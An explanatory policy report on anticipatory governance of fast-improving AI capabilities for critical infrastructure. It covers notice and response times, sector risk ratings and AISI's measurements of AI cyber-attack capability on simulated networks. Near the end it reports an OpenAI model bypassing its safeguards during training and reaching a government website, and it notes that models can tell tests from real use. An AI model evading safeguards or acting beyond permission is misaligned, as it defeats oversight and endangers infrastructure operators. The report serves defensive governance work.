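# Anticipatory governance of fast-moving AI capabilities: tracking trends and protecting critical national infrastructure

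## What it means to govern AI in advance

Anticipatory governance means preparing institutions for a technology's effects while those effects are still uncertain. Scholars of nanotechnology developed the idea in the 2000s, and international bodies have since extended it to artificial intelligence. One of its most pressing uses is protecting critical national infrastructure (CNI), the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, health, finance and communications. Some AI capabilities that threaten these systems, such as finding flaws in software, improve within months, while many of the protections take years to put in place.

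Whether a protection arrives in time depends on two durations. The notice period, N, is the time between a government learning of a capability and hostile actors being able to use it. The response time, R, is the time needed to decide on a protective measure, pay for it and complete it. If work starts when the government learns of the capability, the protection succeeds only when

R < N

Suppose a government learns that a new AI model can exploit two weaknesses at a water company, and expects attackers to have the same ability in six months. One weakness is a software flaw that engineers can repair in a week. That leaves about 25 weeks to spare, so the government has time to check the evidence before it raises the alarm. The other weakness is in control equipment across the whole network, which will take ten years to replace. If replacement starts on the day of the warning, some of the network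 will stay exposed for nine and a half years after attackers gain the ability. To finish in time, the company would have had to start nine and a half years before anyone saw the capability.

Response time also includes the time spent deciding. A one-week repair that waits eight months for approval takes more than eight months, and in this example it fails.

Where R is larger than N, a government can try to learn of capabilities sooner, for instance by getting information from AI companies before release, which Executive Order 14409 addresses in the United States. It can also help defenders work faster, as Anthropic set out to do by giving them early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Neither step closes a gap of nine years, so a government must start the slowest protections before the capability exists, based on a trend, and limit the damage an attack could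 do in the meantime.

### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist David Guston and colleagues developed anticipatory governance at Arizona State University's Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which the US National Science Foundation funded from 2005. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) was an early statement of the approach. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defined it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three main parts are foresight (working out several plausible futures), engagement (bringing the public into the discussion) and integration (having social scientists work alongside laboratory scientists). Guston placed the approach between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it, a range that includes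 licences, liability rules, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, put more weight on action. Tõnurist and Hanson's *Anticipatory innovation governance* set out a version for public administrations, and the OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) described it as a capacity to explore possibilities, experiment and keep learning. On this view, a ministry governs only when it acts on the scenarios it writes. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) named five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applied all five to AI.

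Strategic intelligence, meaning usable knowledge about where a technology is heading, matters most for infrastructure. The tools Perset and colleagues recommend include the OECD's AI incident monitor, which can reveal weak signals of later threats. But incidents are things that have already gone wrong, so a government that wants advance warning also has to measure what models can do before anyone misuses them.

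Protecting infrastructure also differs in aim from Guston's original programme. His centre hoped to influence nanotechnology itself, and in one case it succeeded. Researchers building a device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of their work after a scenario workshop. A government may have little influence over the AI models that threaten its power grid, particularly if a foreign company trains them, but it can still change the grid.

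### How anticipation differs from forecasting

A forecaster estimates what will happen and how likely it is. Guston insisted that anticipating is different, and traced the word to Latin roots for taking possession of a thing beforehand. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 60 per cent chance that AI models will be able to break into a certain type of industrial controller by next summer. A ministry that anticipates would use that estimate as one input, consider what would follow if the capability came much earlier or much later, and decide who would do what in each case.

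The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation* gives several reasons not to base policy on forecasts alone. Expertise in a subject is a poor guide to skill at predicting it. Forecasters can offer a range instead of a single figure, but readers tend to treat the middle of the range as the real future and ignore the unlikely ends. That habit is dangerous for infrastructure, because a capability that arrives at the early end of the range leaves the least time to prepare. The OECD also quotes Pierre Wack, who pioneered scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right, and warned that they "fail you just when you would need them most."

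Forecasting is still useful. A company that starts a ten-year replacement today is acting on some view of the next ten years, and a measured trend is a better basis for that view than a guess. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, lists trend analysis among the methods of anticipatory governance, along with scenarios and horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change).

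### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Two older ideas explain why R is so often larger than N for governments. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the "dilemma of control", now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later, people can see the effects, but by then the economy depends on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

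This dilemma affects infrastructure in two ways, through AI models and through the equipment itself. A developer can alter or withhold a model before release, when its uses are least clear, but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The same problem arises with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and refrigeration. An engineer can add a security feature to a design at little cost, but adding it to equipment that already runs a city's water supply may mean shutting down part of the supply.

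*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective measure, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

The narrower pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The Centre for Future Generations reports in *The closing window for AI governance* that the European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, and it expects the law to be difficult to amend. Rules can also become less effective after they pass. Some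 identify risky models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not capture.

Lawmakers have some defences against the pacing problem. The AI Act's drafters tried not to tie it to particular technologies, so that it could survive technical change. Many protective steps also need no new law, since an agency can warn operators within a day. The problem is most serious where protection depends on a new legal duty or public money, because both usually need a legislature's approval.

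Slow lawmaking adds directly to R in the inequality. Waiting for better evidence uses up N, and it also increases R if operators keep installing vulnerable equipment in the meantime.

### Infrastructure, operators, models and agencies

Countries define critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. A 2001 US law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition in the UK government's *Sector Security and Resilience Plans* (2016) is also based on major harm to essential services, including harm that could kill many people. According to the NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer*, the British department responsible for each sector turns such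 a definition into a list by identifying the essential functions first, then the systems that provide them and the organisations that run those systems. It also records what a failure would do within the sector and beyond it. An obscure computer can therefore count as critical if a hospital or a payment system cannot work without it.

Operators, the organisations that run critical infrastructure, are often private companies. The UK government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2017* (2017) acknowledges that private owners hold a significant proportion of British critical national infrastructure. A government that learns of a danger therefore often cannot repair the equipment itself, and its response time has to include the time it takes to persuade, pay or compel someone else to do it.

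A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, which means governments do not automatically know what the most capable models can do. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, anyone can download, run and modify. Whether a model is open-weight matters for the notice period. While a capability exists only in a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can restrict who uses it and watch for misuse. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, an attacker can run it privately and try to remove its safeguards.

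Five public bodies recur in the events of 2025 and 2026:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country's organisations on defending their computers and helps them respond to attacks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models and is the main point of contact on testing between AI companies and the federal government.
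- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within the Department of Homeland Security, warns infrastructure operators about threats and helps them reduce their exposure.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

### The objection that prediction is futile

This preparation seems to require knowing what AI will be able to do and when, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone knows. Wack called it foolish even to try to forecast the future. Collingridge held that a technology's social effects are impossible to predict early on, and he argued against relying on better prediction as the solution. The *International AI Safety Report* considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. A government that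 planned its defences around only one of those paths could waste a great deal of money or prepare for the wrong attack.

The objection is valid against plans that depend on an exact date, but most protective decisions do not need one. Suppose the best estimate of the notice period is three months to two years. Engineers who need a week to repair a flaw will finish in time even if the notice is only three months. A replacement programme that takes ten years will be late even with two years' notice, so its owner gains nothing by waiting for a more precise estimate. The exact figure matters only for measures that take between three months and two years, such as hiring and training a security team.

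For those measures, a government can use a trigger, which is an observable event that sets off an action agreed in advance. For example, it might decide that if any model completes a full simulated attack on a substation without human help, grid companies will disconnect remote access to certain equipment within 30 days. Nobody has to predict when the event will occur. But the trigger has to be set well below the level of capability that would cause real harm, so that there is time to complete the response before models reach that level.

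Many AI companies have already made commitments of this form by publishing safety frameworks under which they add safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold. Safeguards can therefore be triggered by reasonable suspicion, without proof. The same experts say there is still limited evidence that these frameworks reduce harm, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply.

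Ranges and triggers also have weaknesses. The true date may fall outside the range, the kind of failure Wack had in mind. Triggers depend on tests, which have become less reliable as models have got better at distinguishing tests from real use. A government that prepares for the early end of a wide range will also pay for some protections sooner than necessary. That expense is easier to accept for measures that are useful anyway, such as keeping tested backups, which help after ordinary equipment failures as well as attacks.

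Governments seem to have more trouble acting on predictions than making them. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* compared Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States and found that all four had ways of spotting new risks but often struggled to act on what they found. Ireland, for instance, had no standard procedure for emerging risks that cut across departments. A US official told the researchers that leaders may be reluctant to take on a new responsibility without matching resources. Tõnurist and Orlik's *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* likewise reports that few governments use anticipatory methods systematically, and that the work is poorly connected to policymaking. Uncertainty can make this worse by giving officials an excuse not to act. The OECD observed in 2020 that doing nothing is sometimes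 easier for officials than intervening, because they don't have to justify a risky decision.

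## Choosing which AI capabilities to watch and which sectors they threaten

No government can test every AI model for everything, and most of what models can do poses no danger to a power station or a hospital. A government therefore has to choose a few capability areas to watch, meaning groups of related tasks in which it can track AI progress, such as finding software flaws or planning biological experiments. One workable procedure is to list the areas that might matter, match each to a service that could fail, and rank the pairs by how fast the capability is improving, how exposed the sector is and how long it would take to protect.

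### Listing the candidates

Five areas belong on almost any first list:

- Finding and exploiting software flaws. Nearly every essential service runs on software, and an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a popular product can break into many operators at once.
- Biology and chemistry. A model that helps someone make a pathogen or a poison threatens health services most directly.
- Autonomous action, meaning long series of steps without human help. It lets one attacker run many attacks at the same time, and a model might also do damage that nobody asked for.
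- Persuasion and fraud. Models can write convincing messages and imitate voices, which helps criminals trick staff into giving up passwords or customers into sending money.
- Mathematics. It looks harmless, but the encryption that protects payments and remote connections relies on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments measure AI progress themselves, instead of convening experts each time a new application surprises them. It recommends tracking the harms of AI systems already in use, the progress of AI research, and the maturity of AI in fields of special interest, including security. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring as repeating the measurement so that changes become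 visible. A government that saw research on AI for cyberattacks growing sharply, for example, could put more money into cyberdefence.

They favored keeping the core of this work inside government because officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use. The work also trains specialists whom other departments can consult, and a government that owns its datasets and tools can apply them to new questions without depending on a contractor. They also expected that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

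Britain and the United States have since adopted part of the proposal. In 2023, both announced institutes for testing AI models, the forerunners of today's AISI and CAISI. AISI and CAISI have gone further than the proposal by testing some models before release, whereas Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test products that any customer could buy. Progress has been slower on systematically tracking how AI spreads through each sector and the harm it does there.

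Whittlestone and Clark's proposal assumes that governments can learn a great deal from published papers and public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). This is less true now, because a government that relied on those sources would miss the progress in companies' unreleased models.

### Tracing each capability to a service

A capability endangers a water supply only if somebody obtains it, uses it and succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this path into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Suppose a company trains a model that can find flaws in remote-access software (development). A year later, an open-weight model can do the same (diffusion). A criminal gang runs it against water companies (use), breaks into one and locks the pump controls (initial harm). A town loses its water and its hospital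 cancels operations (impact).

During the first two steps, companies and governments can still act on the AI itself, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. After that they have to change the world around it, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. They distinguish three kinds:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The water company could stop publishing details of its control equipment, and police forces could agree to pursue attackers across borders.
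- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company could repair the flaw, or require a second person to approve any change to the pumps.
- Remedy reduces the damage after an attack has succeeded, for example with manual controls, spare parts and bottled water.

The main argument for adaptation is that training costs are falling. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, rules aimed at developers have to cover more of them, and a single developer who ignores the rules can undo much of their effect. Strengthening a pump's control system helps protect it regardless of who built the model used in an attack.

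Bernardi and colleagues use cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one of their examples, but they make no claim about how likely such attacks are or how well the suggested measures would work. A ministry can use their method to think of options, but not to decide which to fund first.

The diffusion step also requires judging who the attackers are. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the head of the NCSC, reports more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed about three quarters of them were linked to states. A criminal gang may have to wait until a capable model is on sale or free to download, but a state might build its own or steal one, so a public release date is a poor guide to when the danger begins.

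### Ranking by speed, exposure and time to protect

Of the three criteria, speed of progress belongs to the capability area and needs its own measurements. The other two depend on the sector.

A sector's exposure is how easily an attack could stop its service and how much harm would follow. Incident counts can be a misleading measure of exposure. According to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026), Australian authorities responded to 576 incidents aimed at the federal government or critical infrastructure in 2025-26, up from 461 the year before. Yet incidents affecting national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23, and none of the year's 1,524 incidents cut off an essential system. Measuring how long services stay down and how often one failure causes another would be more useful. Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of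 critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) describes an Australian engineering academy's call for those measurements in November 2026. Without them, officials have to rate a sector's exposure largely by judgement.

The time needed to protect a service depends heavily on how much old equipment it uses. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 28 per cent of the British public sector's IT counted as "risky legacy" in 2024, meaning outdated, hard to update and at high risk of attack. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in such technology at scale across critical infrastructure. A service that cannot replace or isolate its old systems by then should have higher priority.

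Legal deadlines give a rough idea of how long protection takes. *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that Australia issued rules in June 2026 requiring operators of water, electricity, gas and several other kinds of asset to manage risks such as legacy systems and the use of AI. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre gives existing operators until June 2027 to deal with the newly listed risks and until June 2028 for the other measures. Even then, a company can comply by reducing the risk from an old system without replacing it. The rules do not cover hospitals or banks, so a ministry would need separate estimates for them.

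The ratings below apply the three criteria to three capability areas and three services. Each rating shows how much priority a government should give to watching one pairing of capability and service. The ratings are illustrative judgements for a typical rich country.

| Capability area | Water | Hospitals | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws (fast progress) | High. Old control equipment is hard to repair and takes years to replace, and a whole town may depend on one plant. | High. Hospitals cannot easily switch off clinical systems to repair them, and delays to treatment can kill. | Medium. Banks are attractive targets, but most have large security teams that can repair software quickly. |
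| Persuasion and fraud (progress hard to measure) | Medium. A deceived employee could give an attacker remote access, but extra approval checks take only months to introduce. | Medium. Busy staff and many outside suppliers make deception easier. Better identity checks would help fairly soon. | High. A successful deception moves money at once, and a bank cannot train all its customers. |
| Biology and chemistry (progress uncertain outside the laboratory) | Medium. An attacker would still need materials and access, but monitoring for unusual contaminants takes time to install. | High. An outbreak would fill beds and make staff ill at the same time, and new capacity takes years to build. | Low. The main effect would be staff absence, and many employees can work from home. |

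The time needed to protect a sector changes several of these ratings. Criminals have more to gain from breaking into a bank than into a waterworks, but the waterworks rates higher for software flaws because it needs a much earlier warning. A government should not simply average the three criteria, because a very long replacement time can justify a high rating by itself.

The ratings also vary within a sector. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is less exposed than one that cannot. A small bank may depend on the same outside software supplier as dozens of others. A ministry should therefore record the reason for each rating, so that operators can correct it and officials know when to revise it.

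### How governments have assessed AI risk by sector

The United States tried to assess every sector at once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to submit their first AI risk assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency compared the results across sectors, and DHS drew on that comparison for the safety guidelines it published for infrastructure owners in April 2024, Security Intelligence reported.

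The agencies all submitted their assessments, but the quality was poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified six activities that form the basis of a sound assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that no agency had fully carried out all six, partly because DHS's instructions did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how probable it was. Without those two estimates, nobody could say whether AI posed a greater danger to dams or to hospitals. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says* reported that GAO asked DHS to improve its template quickly.

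In January 2025, a month after GAO's report, President Trump revoked the order, ending its requirement that agencies repeat the assessments every year. Operators could still follow the 2024 guidelines, which were advisory, and a November 2024 DHS framework, which Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes as voluntary. The framework divided responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies, operators, civil society and government.

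The *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025), from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, covers cyber, supply-chain, physical, natural and personnel risks, and rates each one by plausibility and worst-case damage. Attacks through outside suppliers ranked first for plausibility, and an extreme cyber incident ranked first for damage. The risk from adopting AI was not in the top five on either measure.

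That low placing is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, because the Centre listed "AI implementation risk" separately. An AI-assisted attack on a power company could equally count as an extreme cyber incident or an attack through a supplier, both of which ranked near the top. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition instead calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier" for energy, water, transport, banking, health and communications, partly because AI tools let unskilled attackers use techniques that used to require expertise and money. Treating AI as something that worsens other risks is more accurate than listing it separately, but giving six sectors the same label doesn't help a minister choose between them. Rating risks only by plausibility and damage also leaves out time, so a government might put off a ten-year replacement because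 an attack seemed unlikely this year.

### Where the choice goes wrong

A government can end up watching whatever is easiest to test. An AI's ability to exploit software flaws is easy to test because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. Realistic tests of fraud require deceiving people who don't know they are in an experiment, which is ethically difficult. Whittlestone and Clark found a similar problem in robotics, where physical conditions vary, experiments are expensive and the equipment breaks. Amazon's annual contest for warehouse robots ran only from 2015 to 2017. Without test results, officials can easily assume that a capability isn't improving.

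The simplest safeguard is to rate such areas "unknown" instead of "low", and to reserve part of the testing budget for developing new tests. Until those tests exist, rough indicators can help. Whittlestone and Clark suggest tracking the computing power and data that go into a field, which may rise before performance does. For fraud, banks can report how much money their customers lose and which methods the criminals use.

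The other mistake is to miss an area because its threat arrives by an unexpected route. In the April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, the attackers deceived an offshore service provider and obtained the logins of employees with access to the retailer's operational systems. Ransomware then forced the company and its suppliers to process orders by hand for several weeks, and the attack cost hundreds of millions. The Centre does not attribute the attack to AI, but a food retailer that watched only for AI models able to break its own software would have had no warning of a similar attack that used AI.

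Mathematics is an even less obvious route. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. The table above has no row for mathematics, and a water or banking regulator might well leave it out.

Some incidents may involve no attacker. Mills reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and accessed an Australian government website, and that the Australian authorities did not hear of it until September. Bernardi and colleagues allow for accidents as well as misuse, but in their account a capability spreads before it is used. A model that acts during training skips that step, so a government that relies on the time between a capability's appearance and its spread would get no warning.

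Tracing backwards from a harm can catch some of these cases. Bernardi and colleagues recommend starting with one harm, such as a break-in to a sensitive computer system, and listing the different uses of AI that could lead to it. For a water company, officials could start with a town losing its supply and ask plant engineers what might cause it. WaterISAC's *Australian Risk Advisory for Critical Infrastructure* warns that outsiders may recruit trusted employees with money or ideology, a possible cause that a software test would never reveal. Officials would then add persuasion to the list of AI capabilities to watch for the water sector, even if no model had ever found a flaw in a pump controller.

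## Measuring how fast a capability is improving

Officials need to know how fast each capability they watch is improving. The most developed measurements concern cyberattacks. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It then calculates the doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double.

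### How AISI measures a time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method:

1. AISI assembles a set of self-contained tasks. In each one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
2. It gives every task a length. Human experts attempted over a third of the tasks against the clock, and experts estimated the time for the rest.
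3. Each model attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how much computing power it can use.
4. AISI works out how the model's success rate changes with the length of the task, and finds the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This is the model's time horizon.
5. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time. The curve gives the doubling time.

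Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's set. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate that the tester chooses. A common way to model the probability p of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes is

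p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a reflects the model's overall skill, and b is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.5 gives ln t = a/b, and setting it to 0.8 gives ln t = (a − ln 4)/b. If b is 1, the 50 per cent horizon is four times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. One news story about hour-long tasks and another about 15-minute tasks could therefore describe the same model. An attacker who can retry after a failure may need only the lower success rate.

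The choice matters less for the doubling time, because both horizons double at the same rate if b stays about the same from one model to the next. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both.

### From doubling times to dates

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, much shorter than the estimate of about eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI described the earlier figure as an upper bound. Part of the difference comes from the periods measured. The earlier trend includes models from early 2023, while the newer one starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

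AISI also checked whether any single model was responsible for the result. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research non-profit METR measures time horizons for software engineering, a broader but related skill. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

A doubling time D can be turned into a forecast with one formula:

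months needed = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). The table shows how long that would take at each rate. METR's rate is for software tasks, so its row applies only if cyber skills improve equally fast.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 39 months |
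| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 23 months |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 20 to 25 months |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 21 months |

Counting from the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the slower AISI rate implies that models would be able to do AISI's tasks of more than eight hours around the end of 2028, and the faster rate implies August 2027. But by May 2026, more than a year before the earlier date, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of these tasks on every attempt and within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

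The narrow range of 4.1 to 5.0 months did not indicate this. The range shows that the past trend did not depend on any one model, but it is not a margin of error for the next model. AISI warns that its exponential curve describes past results imperfectly and is not a prediction.

Calculating a new trend from the unexpected result would be equally wrong. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours in eight months implies a doubling time of about 1.6 months, but that figure relies on only two models. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend when it came out, some of the apparent progress was just catching up to the trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

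Six tasks are also too few to measure such capable models precisely. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of the eight-hour cyber tasks that AISI might have written. It would still have a 26 per cent chance of solving all six if they were chosen at random (0.8⁶), and a model that could solve only 61 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the results cannot show how well the models would do on work that takes a week.

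A ministry can still plan with the trend, as long as it also considers what it would do if the next model arrived two or three doublings early. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would have nine to 14 fewer months to prepare.

### How the computing budget changes the result

The limit of 2.5 million tokens lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms, but it also hides some of what the newer ones can do. According to AISI, raising the limit used to make little difference because many models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

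AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, tested models at a range of token budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, the time horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. A slope that much steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would shorten five months to about three.

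A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A model can therefore run out of tokens on a long task that it could have finished with a larger budget. Long tasks also matter most for infrastructure, because breaking into a whole network takes much longer than exploiting a single flaw.

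The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier finding that Mythos Preview solved every task of more than eight hours under the same limit. One possible reason is that the calculation uses all the tasks, so failures on shorter ones can lower a model's horizon even if it solves the longest. The two analyses may also cover different models. Officials should compare time horizons only within a single analysis, and should ask for the token budget behind any quoted horizon.

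Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs and keep track of its work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how AISI spent two weeks improving one, after which the same model reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens it had needed before. A state or a well-funded criminal gang could make similar improvements.

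### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Time horizons are measured on separate, self-contained tasks, but a real attacker has to combine many steps, such as finding a weak machine, stealing a password and moving to a more important computer. AISI tests this ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two such scenarios. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a kind of operational technology. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

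In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range. A newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that tested only the first version would have missed this improvement, so governments need to retest models when developers update them.

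Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI later gave the result as three of ten. A difference that small means little, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

A low success rate can still be dangerous. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, the failed attempts might alert the security team. These two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results do not measure how often a model would get past active defenders.

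Results on long attacks can also change suddenly. If one mistake ends a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the attack in 19 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent reliability per step, it will complete 72 per cent. Real models can retry a step, so the numbers would differ, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly increase the success rate. Recording how many steps a model completes, as AISI does, gives earlier warning than counting only full successes.

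#### Zero Energy

AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the hardest so far. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a commercial research company's network, not a power station's. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

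In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every one of its 12 runs. The model before it, GPT-6 Astra, did the same on the 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

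AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to go unsolved for much longer. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about the models, since a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human helper could improve their results. It does not mean that they would succeed at least as often against a real power company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

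- The developers' safeguards against misuse were off.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alert.
- AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other differences could make a real network easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and had none of the outdated systems that many infrastructure operators still use. The result is evidence that good security controls may not stop a capable model if nobody is watching the network.

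The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol than AISI did. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest group.

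On Zero Energy, the result went from no successes to success in every completed run between the same two models. A government needs tests at several levels of difficulty to see how large an improvement is, because a reader who saw only AISI's test might think that GPT-6 Astra could break into almost anything, and one who saw only the Elite challenges might think that nothing had changed.

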